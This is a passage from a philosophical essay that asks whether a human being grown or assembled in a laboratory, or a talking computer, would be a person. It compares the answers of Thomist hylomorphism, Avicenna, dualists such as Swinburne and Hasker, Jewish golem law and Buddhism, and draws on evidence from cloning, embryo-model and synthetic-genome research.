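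Marmodoro and Page (2016) read Aquinas more strictly in *Aquinas on Forms, Substances and Artifacts*, and on their reading the first premise is doubtful. They reject the view that a substance is any whole with powers its parts lack, because a computer would then be a substance. They hold that in a substance the form alone must be responsible for what the whole and each of its parts are, and that a craftsman's contribution interferes with this. The assembled woman may therefore not be a substance, because her makers decided what every part of her would be. But her own metabolism starts replacing their work as soon as she is alive. After a year, she will have built much of her body herself, and it would be strange to say that she was still an artifact like a hammock. The difficulty hardly arises for the grown person, because her makers built only one cell.

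Aquinas would have been surprised to see the assembled woman alive. He thought that even an angel couldn't form a human body without something like a seed, so God must have formed the first one directly. On this view, we should expect the laboratory to produce a corpse, or at least never to succeed. However, a synthesised egg cell is arguably something like a seed. Aquinas's expectation also depends a good deal on medieval biology, and we could drop it without giving up his account of form.

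### When a body is ready for reason

The argument shows at most that the synthesised body has some kind of soul, which might be only an animal's. Aquinas thought natural causes could supply an animal's soul. In *Of The Production Of Man From Man As To The Soul*, another article of the *Summa*, he mentions creatures that get their souls from the power of the elements when something rots. But he thought a rational soul had to come from God, for the reasons discussed earlier. So a hylomorphist who wants to know whether the laboratory will produce an animal or a person has to ask when God gives rational souls.

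Donceel answers that matter and form must fit each other. He says that even God can't put a human soul into a rock or a plant, any more than he can make the outline of a circle square. A rational soul needs a brain developed enough for imagination and memory, because the intellect depends on them even though it has no organ of its own. The assembled woman has such a brain on her first morning, so her matter is ready. If God withheld the soul, the body would presumably live as an animal. Reimers says in *Ensoulment Problems* that, on Aquinas's account, a fetus can likewise develop only as an animal unless a rational soul arrives. A hylomorphist has little reason to expect a mimic, since a body without an intellect shouldn't be able to talk sense.

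The same principle counts against computers. The Thomistic Philosophy Page's *Robots* (2025) describes how Aquinas dealt with reports of magicians' statues that spoke. He argued that understanding in a physical thing requires sensation, that sensation requires touch, and that touch requires an organ with a balance of qualities not found in stone, wax or metal. He concluded that if a statue did say something intelligent, a demon must be speaking. Cooper (2025), in *Examining Aristotle's Substance*, argues that advances in AI autonomy could justify rethinking the distinction between artefacts and natural substances. But on Feser's account a substance needs ends of its own, and a machine could run for years without supervision while pursuing only the ends its designers gave it.

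*Robots* also concludes that nothing artificially created can be a person, because only God can create a rational soul. But God could still give one to the assembled woman. *Robots* accepts that abstract thought would show that a thing had a rational soul. So if the assembled woman could understand a proof in geometry, a follower of Aquinas should conclude that she had a soul and that God had made it.

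The grown person begins as a single cell, which raises the further question of when she would get a rational soul. Aristotle thought that a human embryo first has a nutritive soul like a plant's, then a sensitive soul like an animal's, and finally a rational soul. Aquinas agreed, and held that each soul replaces the one before. According to Wallace (1995), in *St. Thomas on the Beginning and Ending of Human Life*, Aquinas put the last change at forty days for boys and ninety for girls. Donceel compares such changes to water that gets steadily hotter and then suddenly turns into steam.

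Donceel thinks Aquinas was right to say that the rational soul arrives late, because the shape of a statue can't exist before the statue does. Reimers thinks Aquinas was solving a biological problem that no longer exists, the problem of how the father's seed, which Aquinas regarded as rather like a plant, could turn into a baby. If Aquinas had known that a fertilised egg is a new organism that develops into an adult because of its own structure, he could have said that it has a rational soul from the start. Donceel and Reimers both assume that the embryo becomes human when the rational soul arrives, but Vanden Bout (2013) argues in *Thomas Aquinas and the Generation of the Embryo* that for Aquinas the embryo is human before then.

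On Reimers's view, the synthesised egg cell could be a person years before the child can talk. On Donceel's view, it lives first as a plant does and then as an animal does, before it can become a person. Both would expect to see the same embryo and the same child, so watching her grow wouldn't settle their disagreement.

### A boy made from clay

The Persian philosopher Avicenna, who died in 1037, thought that human beings could arise without parents and sometimes did. According to Bertolacci's *Averroes Against Avicenna on Human Spontaneous Generation*, he believed that great floods occasionally wiped out animal life, which then began again in this way. The elements would first have to mix in the right proportions under a rare arrangement of the stars, and the mixture would then have to blend again. He thought a womb was needed only for protection. A non-bodily mind called the Active Intellect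 would supply the form in place of the father's seed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Influence of Arabic and Islamic Philosophy on the Latin West* lists this idea of a "giver of forms" among the Arabic theories that influenced medieval Europe.

In the following century Averroes was amazed that a philosopher as famous as Avicenna could think that a man might come from earth, as people believed a mouse could. He argued that a form as complex as a human being's can exist only in suitably structured matter. Bertolacci points out that this was unfair to Avicenna, who had required several stages of mixing and hadn't compared men to mice. Averroes's objection also doesn't apply to the woman assembled in the laboratory, because her matter is structured exactly as ours is.

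Averroes's older contemporary Ibn Tufayl used the idea in his philosophical tale *Hayy ibn Yaqzan*, whose hero grows up alone on an island. The tale gives two accounts of how Hayy got there. In one, a princess puts her baby in an ark and the tide carries him ashore. In the other, a mass of clay ferments in the island's mild climate until a bubble forms in the middle, and a spirit from God joins it. The heart, brain and liver form around it, the clay cracks open, and a hungry baby cries out. Goodman (2023) observes that God is active in both versions but appears in a different guise in each.

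Ibn Tufayl compares the spirit to sunlight, which falls on everything. Thin air doesn't visibly reflect it, rough objects reflect it a little, and a mirror reflects it well. God's spirit is likewise always available, and what a creature receives from it depends on what the creature is like. On this view, a laboratory would only have to make a body that can receive the spirit well. Avicenna and Ibn Tufayl can therefore predict with some confidence that the result would be a person, whereas Aquinas has to ask whether God will choose to create a soul.

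From then on the two stories are the same. A doe nurses Hayy, he learns to imitate the calls of deer, and he eventually reasons his way to the existence of God. It makes no difference to his mind whether he ever had a mother. (Davidson might have more trouble with the story, since Hayy does all this before he has a language.)

### A soul that moves the brain

Substance dualists think that the mind or soul is a thing distinct from the body. Their best-known recent defender is the British philosopher Richard Swinburne, whose books include *The Evolution of the Soul* (1986). He asks you to imagine surgeons putting the two halves of your brain into two bodies. Both resulting people might claim to be you. You could know everything about their bodies and memories and still not know which, if either, was you. Swinburne infers that there is a further fact about which one is you, and that it depends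 on where your soul has gone.

He compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb shines only in a working socket, and a soul has thoughts and feelings only while it is connected to a working brain. So he can easily explain why anaesthetics work. But he doesn't think any law of nature could explain why a particular brain gets one soul and not another, and he attributes this to God.

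On Swinburne's theory, the laboratory will probably get a person, because souls regularly accompany working human brains and he thinks that God has reasons to want people to exist. But nothing about the body guarantees it. If God did leave the assembled woman without a soul, Swinburne's view has a consequence that we could in principle check:

1. In an ordinary person, the soul's decisions affect what some neurons do.
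2. In a copy with no soul, nothing has these effects.
3. So some of the copy's neurons will behave differently from the original's, and eventually its body will too.

How differently a copy without a soul would behave from an ordinary person depends on how much souls do. If souls start every deliberate action, the copy might lie still, breathing and digesting. If they only help us choose between options, it might talk normally but make odd decisions.

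Because some physical events are a matter of chance, one odd decision wouldn't prove anything. Suppose physics gives a certain neuron a 50% chance of firing at a certain moment, and the soul raises this to 60%. If we observe *n* such moments, the typical error in our estimate of the chance is about

*√(p(1 − p)/n)*

where *p* is the true chance. With 100 observations this is about 5 percentage points, so a difference of 10 points could just possibly be luck. With 10,000 observations the error is about half a point, and luck is out of the question.

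But once we can measure neurons this well, we no longer need the copy. If souls affect brains, some neurons in ordinary people should behave differently from what physics predicts. Nobody has found such neurons, but nobody has come close to checking a whole working brain. If we checked thoroughly and found no discrepancy, that would be strong evidence against Swinburne's account of how the soul acts. A dualist could still say that the soul has no effect on the brain. A copy without a soul would then behave exactly like a person with one, something like a philosophical zombie, and its makers could never find out that it had no soul.

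### A soul that the brain produces

The American philosopher William Hasker agrees with Swinburne that the mind is an immaterial thing that affects the brain, but he disagrees about its origin. In *The Emergent Self* (1999) he argues for emergent dualism, the view that the brain generates the mind roughly as a magnet generates a magnetic field, which is distinct from the magnet and can act on it. On this view, matter arranged as a working brain gives rise to a single conscious thing, which we couldn't have predicted from the behaviour of matter in simpler arrangements.

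Like materialism, Hasker's theory predicts a person in both cases. If the makers build the right brain, it will produce a mind without any special act by God. Hasker thinks this also explains why animals have minds suited to their brains, which would be rather a coincidence if souls came from outside the brain.

Comparing the assembled woman with her original couldn't tell us whether Hasker was right, because on his theory each brain produces a mind that acts on it. It might help to compare either woman's brain with a calculation of what it should do, based on the physics of simpler things. If the brain did something else, that would be evidence for Hasker's kind of mind or for Swinburne's.

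The comparison with a magnet doesn't explain the hardest part of Hasker's view, which is how a brain with billions of parts could produce a mind with none. A magnetic field is spread out in space and can be stronger in one region than another. Hasker holds that the mind has no parts, because he thinks no collection of parts could have a single unified experience. But on Swinburne's view, God also has to join a soul to those billions of parts, and it isn't obvious that this is easier to understand.

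### The golem that couldn't answer

Jewish tradition has stories about artificial people, whom later writers called golems. In the Babylonian Talmud (Sanhedrin 65b), the rabbi Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira. When the man doesn't answer his questions, Zeira concludes that one of his colleagues made him and tells the man to return to his dust.

Rava's man can walk to somebody's house, so he isn't a corpse, but he can't talk. He seems to be what we called an animal. Zeira's test is a simple version of the language test that Descartes proposed more than a thousand years later. It would work poorly on the person grown in a laboratory, who, like any baby, can't answer anyone for her first year. The Talmud doesn't rule out an artificial person who can talk. Just before the story, Rava says that righteous people could create a world if they wished, and some readers have inferred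 that a maker with no sins could have given the man speech.

Around 1700 the rabbi Zvi Ashkenazi, whose ancestor Elijah of Chelm was said to have made a golem, asked whether a golem could count towards the ten men needed for public prayer. He decided it couldn't, though he saw an argument that it might belong to the family of whoever made it, since the Talmud says that whoever brings up an orphan is like the child's parent and calls the deeds of the righteous their offspring. Against this, he reasoned that Zeira wouldn't have destroyed the man Rava made if that man could have helped make up a quorum. He added that destroying him wasn't murder, because he read the biblical verse about shedding human blood as applying only to people formed inside another person.

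Ashkenazi was deciding a golem's legal status, not whether it had a mind. His point about the womb implies that that law against murder would not protect the assembled woman, however well she talked, but would protect the grown person if a woman had carried her. It is hard to believe that killing someone who can beg for her life would be less serious because of where her body formed. But Ashkenazi didn't have to consider such a case, because Rava's man couldn't speak.

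### A stream that could enter a computer

Buddhists generally deny that anyone has a permanent soul. Many hold instead that a person's mental life is a stream in which each moment of consciousness arises from an earlier one, and that a stream from a previous life joins a new body at conception. They think matter alone can't start such a stream. In this respect they agree with Aquinas and Swinburne, though they don't need God to create anything.

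In an early discourse, the *Mahanidana Sutta*, the Buddha says that if consciousness did not descend into the womb, the new being would not take shape there. Of all the theories, this one predicts most clearly that the synthesised egg cell would stop developing and die if no stream of consciousness joined it. So if the cell did become a healthy child, a stream must have joined it.

In conversations with scientists in 1987, published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), the Dalai Lama said he couldn't rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer, if the machine became able to support one and the person's past actions led there. He joked that a scientist who spent his whole life with computers might be reborn in one. On this view, being made by people or out of metal doesn't in itself rule out consciousness. But he gave no test for when a machine could support it, and a computer, unlike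 an embryo, could presumably go on working whether or not anyone had been reborn in it.

### Twins, test tubes and clones

Identical twins begin as one embryo, which splits during the first two weeks or so. If that embryo had a rational soul from fertilisation, we need to explain what happened to the soul when it split. Wallace points out that two early embryos can also combine into one. He takes both facts as support for Aquinas's view that God gives the soul later, because there would be no soul to divide or lose if God waited until the embryo could no longer split. Embryos reach that stage at about the start of the third week, when the primitive streak appears. But cutting a flatworm in two can produce two flatworms, and we don't conclude that there was no worm before. Someone who believes in a soul from fertilisation can say that one twin keeps it and God creates another for the second.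 In that case, at least one twin got a soul without having a fertilisation of his own.

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which an egg and sperm combine in a dish, has produced more than ten million people since 1978. They talk and reason as well as anyone else. So if God creates souls, he also gives them to people conceived in a laboratory. But IVF is only weak evidence about the synthesised people, since the eggs and sperm come from human parents.

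Cloning goes further, because it doesn't involve fertilisation. A clone develops from an egg whose nucleus has been replaced with one from a body cell. Scientists have cloned sheep and monkeys, but nobody has shown that they have cloned a baby. The neurosurgeon Michael Egnor thinks human cloning will never succeed. He argues that the human intellect is immaterial, so a purely material process can't copy it, and that God wouldn't supply a soul for a clone, because that would mean taking part in something evil. He accepts that a successful human clone would prove him wrong.

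Jay Richards, who like Egnor is a Catholic and thinks the mind is immaterial, disagrees with him in Mind Matters' *If the Mind Is Immaterial, Is Human Cloning Impossible?* Richards says cloning produces something like a late twin rather than a copy of a soul. The clone would resemble the original less than an ordinary identical twin does because she came from a different egg. He answers the argument that God refuses to cooperate with evil by pointing out that people conceived through rape have souls. He concludes that God creates a soul whenever the biological conditions are right.

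Richards clearly has the stronger argument here. But he adds that a successful clone wouldn't count for or against the immaterial soul, because materialists would still have to show that God hadn't supplied one. This protects his view from Egnor's sort of refutation, but it also means that a thinking clone wouldn't support his view, since it would fit materialism just as well.

After scientists reported headless frog embryos in 1997, people wondered about growing headless human clones for spare organs. Mosteller (2005) argues in *Aristotle and Headless Clones* that, for Aristotle, such a body would have a complete human soul. It would still be the kind of being that has a head and can reason, even though somebody had prevented the head from growing. Donceel's principle implies that it would not have a rational soul, because matter without a brain isn't ready for one. So two philosophers who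 both think that the soul is the form of the body can disagree about whether a living human body is a person. They would have much less reason to disagree about the assembled woman, who has everything that either of them requires.

### Life from chemicals

Nobody has yet made a living cell entirely from chemicals, but in 2010 Daniel Gibson, Craig Venter and their colleagues made one with a synthetic genome. They had the DNA of one species of bacterium synthesised in pieces, a little over a million chemical "letters" in all, and used yeast cells to help join the pieces. They then moved the whole genome into a cell of a related species. The cell used the new genome and divided, and its descendants belonged in effect to the first species.

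A follower of Aquinas can accept this experiment. On Aquinas's view, bacteria need only the lowest kind of soul, which natural causes can supply. The scientists brought the right agents to the right material, which is what he said art could do. The experiment is a problem only for someone who thinks DNA must come from a living parent to work. It also falls far short of making a person in a laboratory, because the human genome is about 3,000 times longer than the bacterial one and the rest of the bacterial cell came from something already alive.

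Embryo models are closer to the human case. These are clusters of stem cells, made without an egg or sperm, that organise themselves much as an embryo does. In 2023 Jacob Hanna and his colleagues in Israel reported human models that resembled an embryo about two weeks after fertilisation, though only a few in every hundred clusters formed properly. The same year, researchers in China put monkey models into the wombs of eight monkeys. Three showed early signs of pregnancy, but none of the pregnancies lasted.

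The monkey models were imperfect copies of embryos, and many ordinary embryos with smaller faults die too. This is a simpler explanation for the models' deaths than the lack of a soul. To get evidence about souls, we would need models that matched healthy embryos in every way we could measure and still repeatedly failed.

The guidelines of the International Society for Stem Cell Research, which aren't laws, don't allow that experiment with human cells. They forbid scientists to put a human embryo model into the womb of a woman or an animal. A 2025 update also forbids them to grow one in the laboratory to the point where it might survive as a baby. The update requires a clear scientific reason for making any three-dimensional model, a set point at which to stop, and proper oversight.

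The table shows what each theory predicts, assuming that the makers have accurately copied a human egg cell or an adult body and that the computer talks as well as a person. Egnor has written about cloning, and his row extends that argument to the other cases.

| Theory | Grown person | Assembled person | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialism | Person | Person, though on some views a mimic at first | Disputed |
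| Hylomorphism | Person, if God gives a rational soul; otherwise an animal | Person, if God gives a rational soul; otherwise an animal | Mimic, because it isn't alive |
| Avicenna's giver of forms | Person | Person | Mimic, because its matter isn't suitable |
| Swinburne's dualism | Probably a person | Probably a person; without a soul, it should behave differently from its original | Mimic, unless God gives it a soul |
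| Hasker's emergent dualism | Person | Person | Depends on whether its circuits can generate a mind |
| Buddhist stream of consciousness | Person if a stream joins it; otherwise a corpse | Person if a stream joins it; otherwise probably a corpse | Possibly a person |
| Egnor's view | Not a person | Not a person | Mimic |
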